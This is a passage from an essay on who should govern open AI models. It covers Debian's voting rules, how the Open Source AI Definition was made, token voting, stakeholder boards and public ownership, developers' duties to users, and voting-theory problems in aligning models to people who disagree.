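Ordinary open source projects often write down who may decide what. Noori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects*, collected the governance documents of 710 projects. Where they could compare early and later versions, the average number of distinct roles in the rules rose from about 3.5 to 4. Projects evidently recognise more kinds of participant as they develop, but a role in the rules does not necessarily come with a vote.

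Debian, a free operating system that volunteers have built since 1993, has one of the most democratic sets of rules. The project promises in its social contract to put the interests of its users and the free software community first, but only the project's roughly 1,000 members can vote. They elect a leader every year and can overrule the leader by general resolution.

Debian also protects itself against decisions by a handful of people. For an option to pass, a minimum number of voters must prefer it to the default of leaving things as they are:

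minimum = 3 × (square root of the number of members) / 2

For 1,000 members, this comes to 48. The square root keeps the requirement achievable as the project grows, because quadrupling the membership only doubles the minimum.

In 2010 Debian's members voted to welcome people who contribute in ways other than packaging software, such as translating or writing documentation. They can become full voting members without the right to upload software. Debian shows that a technical project can give people who don't program a binding vote. But they have to earn it through work, so someone who only uses Debian has no vote.

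Debian's members can vote to forbid a change or reverse a decision, but they can't make a volunteer write code, because under the project's constitution nobody has to do work for it. If Debian trained a model, its members could vote for doses to come first and still wait a long time for someone to retrain it.

Debian has not had to test this, because its debates about AI have mostly concerned what it should distribute. In 2025 a member proposed a resolution that a model could not count as free software unless its training data was available under a free licence, but withdrew it before a vote. The result would have affected which models users could install from Debian's main collection, but not how those models answered questions.

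### How the Open Source AI Definition was made

The Open Source Initiative tried to involve a wider range of people when it wrote the Open Source AI Definition. It hired a consultant, Mer Joyce, who ran the process using co-design, a set of methods for sharing decisions with the people they affect (Open Source Initiative, *Mer Joyce*). Anyone could comment on drafts, join a public forum or attend online meetings every two weeks. Four working groups studied Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV, a software library for analysing images.

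More than half of the working group members were people of colour, three quarters were born outside the United States, and a quarter were women, trans or non-binary, though an organiser's article on All Things Open gives slightly different figures. The organisers clearly tried to look beyond the usual participants. But the groups had to judge which parts of an AI system people need to study or modify it, a question for specialists that someone who uses a chatbot to write a report would have struggled to answer.

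The public discussion also had practical barriers. In the Open Source Initiative's 2024 forum thread *We heard you*, one participant asked who had chosen the experts and by what criteria. Another, from Japan, spoke no English and had to translate every draft before taking part.

The working groups voted on whether each component was necessary to use, study, modify or share a system. The organisers then compared each component's total with the average for all components:

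| Component's total votes | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 2 times the average | Required |
| 1.5 to 2 times | Likely required |
| 1 to 1.5 times | Maybe |
| 0.5 to 1 times | Likely not required |
| Less than 0.5 times | Not required |

The organisers' count gave training datasets 20 votes, which made them a "maybe". A critic on the forum recounted and found 28. The critic noticed that only the Llama 2 group had been able to cast negative votes, which had cancelled positive votes from the other groups. The critic said the Llama 2 group included two Meta employees, one of whom voted against requiring data every time. The Open Source Initiative admitted the mistake, apologised, and explained that the organisers had dropped negative votes after the first group because they made voting too complicated.

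The corrected count still doesn't show that the experts wanted to require data. The critic's list has 27 components with a total of 529 votes, an average of 19.6 each. Training datasets therefore scored 1.4 times the average, which is still a "maybe". The critic also objected that the definition requires training code, which had only 25 votes. But the list has a separate line for training code with another 13 votes, so code had 38 if the two lines describe the same thing.

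The method is the bigger problem, because the result depends on how the organisers divide up the list. If they added a dozen trivial components that nobody voted for, the average would fall to 13.6, and training datasets would become "required" without gaining a vote.

One participant, who had voted to require training data, thought the arguments about counting missed the point because leaving the data out was a political decision that the Initiative was entitled to make. That seems right. The Initiative's board had the binding say because it approved the final text, and the working groups and the forum could only advise.

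The process left some people bitter. heise online's *AI definition* reported that Julia Ferraioli, a long-standing member, resigned from the Initiative, complaining of a lack of transparency and saying that people had called her a liar and an enemy of open source. Meta told heise online that it disagreed with the definition, and the Initiative could not stop the company from releasing Llama on its own terms. A year later, FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reported that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, had not changed their minds. Brock argued that the existing definition of open source software was enough and that a second one had begun to undermine it.

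### Three proposals for sharing control

Researchers and campaigners have proposed stronger arrangements. The table puts the same three questions to each and adds whether anyone has tried it.

| Proposal | Who may vote | On what | If the developers disagree | Tried on a real model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token voting | Anyone who holds the project's digital tokens, often with one vote per token | Whatever the project's software controls, usually money | The software can withhold payment | Not in mainstream AI |
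| Stakeholder board | Representatives of groups such as affected communities | Uses of AI that carry a high risk | The representatives can use a veto | No; it remains a proposal |
| Public ownership | Citizens, through the people they elect | Budgets and laws, and possibly a model's charter | The government can change the law or stop the funding | Yes, but without public control over how the model behaves |

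### Voting with tokens

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose rules run as a program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. If members vote to spend money, the program can make the payment without a treasurer's consent. Tan, Merk and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in DAOs*, report that by 2022 over 13,000 DAOs had about 1.6 million members and managed $16 billion.

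For an open model, automatic payment could give a vote some force. Token holders could vote on a charter and fund the next training run only if the developers accepted it. Developers who refused would lose the money, though a rich company might not care.

But people usually buy tokens, so votes go to those with money. Garrido-Merchán warns of control by the wealthy and of low participation, and the two make each other worse. Suppose a project has a million tokens at $1 each. If every holder voted, a company would need just over 500,000 tokens to be sure of winning. If holders of only 10% of the tokens voted, counting the company's own, it could spend about $50,000 on just over 50,000 tokens and decide how the model talked to every health worker.

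A company might not even need to buy the tokens. Votes on a blockchain are often public, so a buyer can pay people for their votes and check that they voted as agreed. Secret votes would make checking harder, but Tan, Merk and colleagues caution that secrecy may also lead members to doubt the result. They also describe "Dark DAOs", in which a cartel uses private software to buy votes without outsiders being able to see it.

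Giving each person one vote would stop wealthier people from having more votes, but one person could still vote many times through fake accounts. The project would have to check identities, which could exclude people without official documents and would remove much of the appeal of an organisation that anyone can join. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues concluded in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (August 2026) that decentralised governance had yet to gain real adoption in mainstream AI.

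### Boards with vetoes

A project could reserve seats for the groups it affects instead of selling votes. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes giving seven groups a part in AI governance: technical practitioners, academics, elected representatives, civil society organisations, industry, affected communities and international partners. Their involvement would depend on the risk. Public comments might be enough for a low-risk use, citizens' panels would discuss a medium-risk one, and a high-risk use would need binding decisions, with vetoes and a right of appeal for the groups.

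A medical app would probably count as high-risk, so a representative of health workers or patients could block an update that made doses harder to find. This would be real power, but mostly over changes. If doses are already hard to find in the current version, a veto would not fix that.

Several vetoes together can also block many proposals, even if each is rarely used. If seven groups each independently objected to one proposal in ten, the chance of a proposal passing would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. In practice, groups would not object at random, and they could negotiate before voting. But the example shows why vetoes may appeal more to people who mainly want to prevent harm than to people who want a fault corrected.

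Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that they have no clear method for choosing who represents a community. Their proposal concerns AI regulation generally, and a veto is harder to enforce on an open model. If a board vetoes a new version before release, the consortium can withhold the weights. After release, a veto covers only the official copy, and a start-up that prefers the rejected version can keep using it.

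### Public ownership

A government already has voters, a budget and ways to remove people who do a bad job. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that open source AI needs public AI, meaning publicly funded models and services run by institutions that answer to the public. Several of them work for organisations that promote public AI.

Their list of such institutions includes governments, public utilities, universities and non-profits. People can vote out a government but not a university's research team or a charity's board, so a model could meet this standard without voters having any influence over its charter.

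Public universities built Apertus on a national supercomputer, and the computing alone would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates, according to *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). Yet the project is largely independent of Swiss political institutions by design, because its scientists wanted to avoid the complications of political input and keep control of decisions about their own project. Sanders and Schneier contrast this with water and electricity services, over which citizens expect more control.

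The scientists have a reasonable case. Politicians who can order a model to put doses first can also order it to praise the government, and China's chatbot rules show where that can lead. Many countries handle a similar problem in public broadcasting by letting parliament set the broadcaster's purpose and budget while journalists choose the stories. A parliament could likewise approve a model's charter and leave the training to engineers. The Swiss survey on the Apertus charter did not transfer that kind of authority.

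Even full control by Swiss voters would not help a health worker in another country. A new cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, is meant to work with the Apertus team, and cooperatives normally give their members votes. The cooperative's value to users will depend on who can join and whether members control anything beyond the service that runs the model.

Current AI, an international partnership founded in Paris in 2025, offers users a different kind of control, over their own use of a chatbot. It aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to companies' AI. It built its experimental chatbot, Alpha Chat, on Apertus in seven weeks. According to Petersen, Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person, shows which tools it is using, and lets people delete all their data with one click. But Current AI and its partners develop and run the chatbot, and Current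 AI has no voters who could replace its leaders.

Public control can also weaken when money runs short. Sanders and Schneier note that AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, but later versions were largely fine-tunes of models from Google and Alibaba. Voters in Singapore could in principle influence the fine-tuning, but not the leanings that came with the original weights. Garrido-Merchán argues more generally that a group that controls only the data, only the computers or only the weights still depends on whoever controls the rest.

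### Cost, delay and capture

Critics say all these arrangements would cost too much. Paying a few hundred people to meet for several weekends would be cheap compared with tens of millions of dollars for computing, but carrying out their decision could cost far more if it meant retraining the model. Sahoo and Chhawacharia would limit the expense by reserving binding decisions for high-risk uses, though they acknowledge that some organisations may still be unable to afford deliberation.

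Delay is harder to avoid. Sahoo and Chhawacharia's plan takes six years to reach full coverage, and Choksi and colleagues found that discussion of most models fades within weeks. A board that had to approve every change would often be discussing a model people had already abandoned. It could instead decide on things that outlast a single version, such as the charter and the rules for testing. Ten months passed between Apertus 1.0 and 1.5, long enough to vote on a charter and train the next version on the result.

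Capture happens when a small group gains control of an institution meant to serve everyone. Companies could fill a board with friendly experts, a ruling party could appoint its supporters, and enthusiasts could gain control by attending every meeting. Tan, Vincent and colleagues accept that public projects can be slow, wasteful and open to capture, but they argue that public money also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, and that governments already spend heavily on AI and could attach better conditions to that spending. They cite the physics laboratory CERN and the web standards body W3C as evidence that carefully designed institutions can resist capture.

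Those examples are evidence that public and shared institutions can produce good technology, but weaker evidence that ordinary users can direct it. Governments appoint the delegates who run CERN. W3C's members are mostly companies and other organisations, and ordinary web users have no vote on its standards.

The health worker might get a binding say sooner from her employer. The charity could write into its rules that staff vote on which model the app uses, when it updates and whether doses come first. If the start-up objected, the charity could hire another one, since the weights are open. The voters would be easy to list, and they would know from daily work how the app behaves. Patients would have no vote unless the charity gave them one, and the health workers could choose only among models that other people had made.

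## Do developers owe anything to users who gave them nothing?

The charity employs its health workers, so it should clearly consult them about an app they have to use. The consortium that trained the model doesn't employ them, took no money from them, made them no promises and has never heard of them. The app may work badly for them without anyone in the consortium having wronged them.

### The gift argument

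The case for owing her nothing goes like this:

1. The developers were free to publish nothing.
2. The user paid nothing, and may decline the model or alter it.
3. The licence disclaims all duties.
4. So the user has no claim on how the model behaves.

Rich Hickey, creator of the programming language Clojure, defended a similar view of software in 2018. In *Open Source is Not About You*, he calls open source "a no-strings-attached gift". He argues that users aren't entitled to new features, a part in the project or anyone's attention, and that if they want something they should make it. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2018) called this "a minimal, functionalist view of open source".

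Hickey has good reasons to resent demands. He used up retirement savings to make Clojure, and he says far fewer than 1% of its users were customers of his company, which still paid people to work on it. He also complains that most proposed changes to Clojure's core came with no tests and a poor explanation of the problem.

Unpaid maintainers can be worse off. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) pairs Hickey's essay with the case of event-stream, a popular software package whose author handed it over to someone who added malware. The author explained that maintaining a popular package brings you nothing once it stops being fun. A maintainer in that position can fairly refuse to spend more time on strangers' requests.

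People have disputed parts of Hickey's account. In *Open source is not about money, or you*, brian d foy doubts his claim that the company was "in no way" building Clojure for profit. One commenter under the essay says it grew out of a quarrel with someone who had contributed a good deal to the project.

Hickey's list consists mostly of claims on a maker's future time. Even if he is right about all of them, other claims are harder to dismiss, such as a user's claim to be warned of a known danger. Nobody has to bake a cake for the neighbours, but someone who does, and knows it contains nuts, has to tell them so that they can decide whether to eat it.

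The premises also fit some people better than others. The argument from exit holds only if people can choose or alter a model, which the health worker can't do. A licence can at most settle what developers owe to people who accept it, and the mother whose child received a double dose didn't accept one.

It helps to separate four things that developers might owe:

- **Not to harm:** they don't release a model that they know gives dangerous doses, and they act if they find out later.
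- **To disclose:** they publish the faults they know about, what they tested and how they chose the model's behaviour.
- **To listen:** they give people a way to report problems, and they consider the reports.
- **To share the decision:** they give people a binding say, such as a vote or veto.

Hickey's argument is strongest against a duty to share the decision with users and weakest against a duty not to harm them. Four opposing arguments also support some of these duties much better than others.

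### Having a say in what affects you

Most people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) identifies this as the intuition behind what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. A model's answers about medicine significantly affect the health worker and her patients. If the principle is right, they should have some influence over those answers.

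Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the principle to Roman law. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he worried about where it led. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections. Robert Goodin accepted such conclusions, arguing in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on any decision that could possibly affect them.

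The word "possibly" makes the principle very broad. If the consortium were deciding whether its model should answer medical questions, nobody could list the affected clinics and patients beforehand, because who is affected would depend partly on the decision. A list of everyone the decision could affect would have no obvious end.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a famous counterexample. Several men hope to marry the same woman, and her choice will affect all of them deeply, but none of them should get a vote. Some decisions belong to the person making them, however much they matter to others. A developer could say the same about publishing a model. Goodin's principle can't settle whether that is true because, as he explains in *Proximity Principle Adieu*, it determines only who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote. Other principles have to determine which matters those are.

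A narrower rival, the all-subjected principle, would give a vote only to people subject to a decision. Andrić (2020) distinguishes two versions, one covering people whom the decision legally binds and the other covering people whom it coerces. The consortium can't fine the health worker or order her to do anything, so neither version gives her a claim to a vote on its charter. Her claim is on her own government, which could regulate medical apps. Similarly, people living in China would have a claim to a say in their government's chatbot rules, but people abroad who merely use the resulting models would not.

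This narrower principle would spare developers many obligations, but it has problems too. Andrić argues that both versions give the wrong answer in some cases. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) try to build the most credible version and find that it still has serious difficulties. They suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

The best reply to Nozick comes from work on charity. Donors claim to help the people they give to, whereas the woman in his example doesn't claim to choose for her suitors' benefit. In *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, Saunders-Hastings and Reich discuss an HIV/AIDS programme the Gates Foundation began in Botswana in 2000. By 2005, AIDS deaths had fallen significantly, but maternal and child deaths had risen. Critics feared that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from primary care, and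 some complained that it had excluded Botswana's elected officials from decisions. The director of a partner organisation accepted that its work might have had a "distorting effect", but said it was not a fund for local health.

Saunders-Hastings and Reich allow donors wide freedom over whether and where to give. They argue that recipients should have a say in how donors give, without claiming that the programme did more harm than good. One of their reasons is that private donors can leave democracy to governments only if political institutions give the people affected a fair say, and people in poor countries have little say over international rules. The health worker's government may likewise have no influence over a foreign consortium. Their other reason is that excluding people from a decision is especially disrespectful when the donor claims to promote their interests.

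Oddly, the point about disrespect implies that an AI consortium claiming to improve rural health would owe health workers more of a say than a company that admits it only wants customers. That seems defensible, because the consortium claims to know what is good for them. The company would still owe them some say, since the point about weak political institutions also applies to businesses.

For Fung and Gray, "a say" can mean much less than a vote, such as a right to speak at a council or a rule that decision-makers must review how their choices affect people. The political theorist Anna Stilz, whose objections they summarise, argues that giving outsiders influence can undermine a group that shares priorities and wants to govern itself. She also points out that universities and churches can legitimately run their own affairs without giving everyone an equal vote. A volunteer software project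 looks like such a group. The all-affected principle therefore gives fairly strong support to a duty to listen, but it supports shared decisions only when the effects are serious and people have no other way to influence them.

### Inviting people to depend on a model

People who invite others to rely on them, knowing that those others could lose heavily by it, owe them some care. A driver doesn't have to pick up a hitchhiker, but one who has taken a hitchhiker halfway across a desert can't just leave them there. Some developers do invite reliance, for instance by announcing that a model is ready for use in clinics. If a clinic then relies on the model, the developers have a duty to that clinic that they wouldn't have had if they had published nothing.

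In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues, roughly, that people should take care not to create false expectations in someone who would suffer a significant loss by relying on them, and that those who have done so should take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning can be enough, so this argument mainly supports a duty to disclose. A developer who learns that a compressed version of a model misreads decimal points in doses should say so publicly, even without time to fix the problem.

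The strongest objection is that people often come to depend on software without being invited to. The developer who wrote event-stream may not have encouraged anyone to build a business on his package. If popularity alone created duties, the most generous programmers would owe the most, and sensible people would stop publishing useful work.

That objection limits the argument to developers who encourage reliance. A page that says "experimental, not tested on medical questions" does very little to encourage it. Even so, the event-stream case suggests one modest duty that applies however a developer advertises a package. Someone who hands over a package that many people install automatically should take some care over who receives it, or warn users that it is changing hands. Doing so takes far less work than years of unpaid maintenance.

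Open weights also create less dependence than a hosted service, because the charity's copy will still run if the consortium disbands. The health worker relies most directly on the charity, which told her to use the app, so the charity owes her the most on this argument. If the consortium invited anyone, it invited downstream developers and deployers.

### Foreseeing harm from far up the chain

A supplier can share responsibility for harm without having invited anyone's trust. Suppose the consortium's own tests showed that its model often gives adult doses for children, and it released the model without fixing or mentioning the fault. The consortium could foresee serious harm and easily reduce the risk. It therefore seems to share responsibility for what happens, even though the model reached the child through a start-up and a charity.

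For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but thought that dealing with it was someone else's job. One, working far from any final use, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation demonstrations from open source parts held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible. Even the technical lead of a company whose software went straight to customers was relieved that programme managers dealt with those customers for him.

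Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can build without knowing much about the rest. This is efficient, but someone who learns to ignore the details of other people's code may also come to ignore the people who use it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which everyone in a supply chain can plausibly blame somebody else.

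Open source developers have a stronger excuse than most, because they give up control on purpose. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) says that open licences remove an author's power over what others do with the code, and that this is "kind of the point". It would be unfair to hold people responsible for what they can't control.

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 members of a project that makes software for swapping faces in videos, which people can use to make art or to make pornography of someone without her consent. A leader of the project lamented that its licence prevented him from restricting harmful uses, though he had helped choose it. Members also argued that others would build the technology anyway, and that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for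 an offensive painting.

They still discouraged uses they objected to. Leaders published a statement against unethical uses, refused technical help to people making pornography, and banned some of those who asked. But one leader, who sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, ignored those uses because the reports helped him improve the software.

Widder, Nafus and colleagues distinguish harms of use, which can occur when the software works as its makers intended, from harms of implementation, which come from faults in the code, data or method. The consortium may have had little power to stop a criminal from using the model to write threatening letters, but if the model gives the health worker the wrong dose, the consortium can correct the next version without restricting anyone's freedom. The excuse that developers lack control is therefore weakest for many of the faults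 that ordinary users complain about.

Hiding the dose among pleasantries falls somewhere in between. The model is doing what its training rewarded, and people who asked for a warm companion may like the result. The consortium can change this, but it must decide whose wishes matter more before treating the behaviour as a simple fault.

A fair division of responsibility would depend on more than who was nearest to the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing it by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the organisation that uses the system remaining the main responsible party. The charity would then be the main party responsible for the health worker's app. But it may not know what the consortium's tests found, and some faults appear only when several parties' work is combined. For example, the original model and the start-up's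 treatment guidelines might each be sound, but the app might confuse milligrams with micrograms once they are combined and compressed. Nobody could have found that fault without testing the finished app.

More than one party can also be responsible for the same harm. If the consortium hid a known fault and the charity skipped its tests, each failed to take a step that might have protected the child, and the charity's carelessness doesn't excuse the consortium.

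This argument mainly supports duties not to harm and to disclose. It also supports a duty to listen to some extent, because developers who give users no way to report problems can't fairly use ignorance as an excuse. Small projects can listen much more closely. Widder and Nafus describe a North Carolina project whose team met community health workers every week for 19 months, then less often for another six, to create one patient intake form. A consortium with users on several continents couldn't do that for all of them, but the start-up might manage it in one district.

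### People whose words trained the model

Many users contributed to the model because it learned from their writing, so the gift argument's premise that users gave nothing is false for them. If people who contribute to something have a claim on how others run it, then those who described their illnesses on a web forum used in training have a claim on how the consortium runs the model.

Laura Valentini makes a similar argument about countries. She lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum but couldn't vote because she wasn't a citizen. According to Fung and Gray, she thinks she was entitled to some influence because she had helped sustain the country's shared arrangements, and that being affected by the result would not have been enough. In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), she concludes that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle can settle every case.

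The comparison with training data is imperfect because a resident who works and obeys the law takes part in a common enterprise, while a forum user whose posts a crawler collected never joined one. The developers may owe that person a request for permission, or payment, but neither would give the person any influence over how the model behaves. Each person's contribution is also tiny. If ten million people wrote equal amounts of the training text, each would have a claim to one ten-millionth of the influence.

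A more serious objection is that this argument favours the wrong people. If influence depended on contribution, someone who had posted in English every day for 20 years would have a large claim, while the health worker, who has perhaps never posted anything, would have none. Speakers of languages with little text online would lose out again, this time because they had supplied too little data.

The argument is stronger for contributors whom developers can identify and whose work they would miss. Aya's one Zulu volunteer and the people who rate answers for hourly pay both qualify, though payment may already settle part of what developers owe the raters. For everyone else, the argument supports disclosing whose work went into the model, and perhaps some respect for their wishes about how their work is used. Most people in Loakman and Lin's survey opposed training on copyrighted work without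 explicit consent, so developers have little reason to assume that people meant their writing as a gift.

### Which arguments support which duties

| Argument | Not to harm | To disclose | To listen | To share the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected interests | Not directly | Yes, since people need information to have a say | Yes | Only for serious effects that people can't influence in other ways |
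| Invited dependence | Yes, towards those who accepted the invitation | Yes | Weakly | No |
| Foreseeable harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, for reports of harm | No |
| Contribution | Not directly | Yes, about whose work the developers used | Yes | Only for large or organised contributions |

These judgements are open to dispute, especially those in the last column. But all four arguments support disclosure, which also takes developers little work compared with running an election. Even someone who accepts most of what Hickey wrote could agree to disclosure, because writing a short warning doesn't commit a developer to managing a community.

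Giving users a say in decisions has much narrower support. A consortium can have a duty to warn a user about a fault without having to give her a vote on its charter.

### A volunteer, a company and a public laboratory

The gift argument applies well to a nurse who spends her evenings fine-tuning a small open model to understand local names for illnesses, then uploads it for anyone to use. She earns nothing from the model, has no staff, and can't test it on every kind of patient.

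She still shouldn't hide a danger she knows about. If she tried 50 questions and found four wrong doses, she should say so on the model's page, which would take her a few minutes. If someone reports a lethal error, she should add a warning or remove the model. She doesn't have to fix the model, answer every message or let strangers vote on the next version. Anyone who wants to use the model in a clinic should do the testing that she can't.

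A company that releases weights to win a market is in a different position, even if its licence is identical. Its users pay nothing, but their adoption helps the company attract customers and developers and weaken rivals, so the release is at least partly an investment. The company also invites people to depend on the model by advertising it, and can afford to test for harms that the nurse would never discover.

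The company should therefore test the model for foreseeable uses, publish the results even when they are embarrassing, and run a complaints process that can lead to changes. It should also disclose how it trained the model to weigh warmth against frankness, since it probably knows. These duties grow with the company's knowledge and resources, so a start-up with five employees owes less testing than Meta or Alibaba.

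None of this gives every user a vote on the company's next model. Its managers can reply that a private business may choose what to make within the law, and that the public should control it through legislation. This is a good answer in a country that can regulate the company, but a much weaker one in the health worker's country if the government there has no practical influence over the model. By Saunders-Hastings and Reich's argument, the company would then have to give people there some real influence over how the model treats them. It could, for example, set up a panel of local health workers whose objections could delay a medical release.

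For a publicly funded laboratory, the gift argument fails at its first step, because people can only give away what is theirs, and taxpayers paid for the computers and salaries. If the grant required an open release, the laboratory also wasn't free to publish nothing. Such laboratories also tend to say they serve the public, which strengthens the objection to making decisions for the public without asking it.

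The laboratory therefore owes the public that pays for it everything the company owes its users, as far as its budget allows. It also owes the public a say in the model's purpose and charter. This needn't include a vote on technical matters. Parliament or an elected board could approve the charter and leave the training to the scientists.

A health worker in another country has paid none of those taxes. She has no claim based on contribution to vote on the laboratory's charter, though any data or ratings she has supplied count as some contribution. The laboratory still owes her honest information about the model and a way to report a dangerous answer. If it promotes the model abroad as a tool for clinics like hers, it owes her more, because it has invited her to depend on the model and claimed to be acting for her good.

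The nurse's position can change in the same way. If thousands of people download her model without her encouragement, she doesn't have to become its full-time maintainer. If she accepts a grant to distribute it to every clinic in the district, she takes on some of the duties of a company or a public laboratory, and part of the grant should pay for the testing.

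## When the people affected disagree, whose values should the model carry?

If the nurse uses part of her grant to ask every clinic how the model should behave, some will want the opposite of what others want. She can listen to all of them and still not know which answer the model should give.

The developer has at least five options. She could follow her own values and say openly what they are, follow the majority, or look for principles that people with different outlooks can all accept. She could also build a model that shows or follows several outlooks, or help each community make its own model.

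### Two groups that want opposite answers

Suppose 100 health workers use the model to write the message about the double dose. Group A has 85 members, who all want answer X, which is warm and vague about the mistake. Group B has 15 members, who all want answer Y, which states it plainly. If p is the chance that the model gives X, then:

share of users who get the answer they want = 0.85 × p + 0.15 × (1 − p)

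| Rule | Chance of X | Group A gets its answer | Group B gets its answer | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 100% | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Match the population | 85% | 85% | 15% | 74.5% |
| Give the worse-off group the best chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Adapt to each user | Depends on who asks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Matching the population looks like a poor compromise, because it satisfies fewer people than majority rule and still gives group B its answer less than one time in six. But there is an argument for it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe an aim called Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them up. Take one answer worth 2 to everybody, and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying favours the first answer, since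 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. If a health worker's benefit is her chance of getting the answer she wants, the product for all 100 is:

p^85 × (1 − p)^15

This is highest when p is 0.85, so a developer who cares about both the total and how evenly people share it has a reason to match the population.

The developers' own values and shared principles are missing from the table because neither depends on how many people want each answer.

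### The developers' own values

The nurse knows the clinics and will have to answer for what the model does. If she thinks frankness matters more than warmth, she can train the model that way and say so on its page, which is more honest than claiming to be neutral. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024) includes a declared leaning among its options for political questions, provided the model's supplier is fully open about it or users can control it. A developer with strong views may also be a small group's best hope. If the nurse sides with group B, its members get Y, which majority rule would never give them.

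A declaration mainly helps people who read it and can choose another model, but the health worker may never see it. Developers also can't declare leanings they don't know about, such as Olmo 3's drift towards pesto.

Gabriel's deeper objection is that building a powerful technology around a single morality, even the true one, would impose it on people who disagree, which he thinks could become a form of domination. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, and a developer who had found the true morality still could not expect to convince everyone with evidence and argument. The objection is serious for a model that every clinic in a country has to use, but weak for a hobbyist's model that people can easily avoid.

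### What the majority wants

Majority rule counts everyone equally. If 85 of 100 health workers want one thing, the other 15 want another, and both groups care equally strongly, it is hard to explain to the 85 why the 15 should get their way.

Whether majority voting is fair over time depends on whether the same people keep losing. Suppose 15 people in a group of 100 lose each vote. If the losers change from vote to vote, everyone gets the answer they want about 85% of the time in the long run, but if the same 15 always lose, they never get it. A religious minority may well lose on one question after another.

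Majority voting has another problem when there are three or more options. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, illustrate it with 23 voters. Suppose the voters are health workers choosing between a warm message, a frank message, and advice to ring a supervisor first:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
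|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Warm | Frank | Supervisor |
| 4 | Warm | Supervisor | Frank |
| 9 | Frank | Supervisor | Warm |
| 4 | Supervisor | Warm | Frank |
| 2 | Supervisor | Frank | Warm |

Warm beats frank by 12 votes to 11, frank beats supervisor by 13 to 10, and supervisor beats warm by 15 to 8. Each health worker ranks the three options consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the model follows, most of the health workers would prefer one of the other two.

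Well-known voting methods get out of the circle in different ways:

- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices, which is supervisor with six. Warm then beats frank, 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs, the method OpenAssistant used, ignores the closest result, which is warm over frank. Frank wins.
- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Supervisor wins with 25 points, ahead of frank with 24 and warm with 20.

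The same votes therefore produce three different winners. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that better design can't completely solve this kind of problem. He wanted a method that turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should agree, and the group's choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. When there are at least three options, the only methods that meet all these conditions copy one person's ranking.

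Conitzer and colleagues say the usual solution is to relax the last condition, which leaves many workable methods with known strengths and weaknesses. They conclude that AI developers should choose among these methods deliberately instead of leaving the choice to a training formula, and should take the same care in deciding who gives feedback and in what form. For example, a jury could rank several answers to each prompt, and a stated voting rule could combine the rankings before training begins. Stating the rule would make the choice of method visible, but it wouldn't show which method is fairest. Gabriel doubts that voting procedures can settle deeper questions, such as whose views should count.

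A model could also choose its answer by lottery. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which set the odds so that no other answer, or mix of answers, would win more votes on average. For the 23 health workers, the odds are 7 in 11 for frank, 3 in 11 for warm and 1 in 11 for supervisor. This is fairer than picking one winner from the circle, but it doesn't protect a minority from a clear majority. With 85 people against 15, the lottery picks X every time.

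### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Developers may be using a voting rule without having chosen one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference training ranks answers by Borda count when raters differ in ways the data don't record, such as income or religion. An answer's Borda score here is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

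The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models have to generalise from limited data, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which this leads a simple reward model to score an answer below one that every rater considered worse.

With only two answers, the Borda count ranks X first, as the majority does. Training can then exaggerate X's lead, as the earlier calculation with pooled ratings showed. With more answers, the Borda count tends to favour answers that few people dislike. Only six of the 23 voters in the example put supervisor first, but only four put it last. The result may be a sensible compromise or a bland answer that nobody much wanted.

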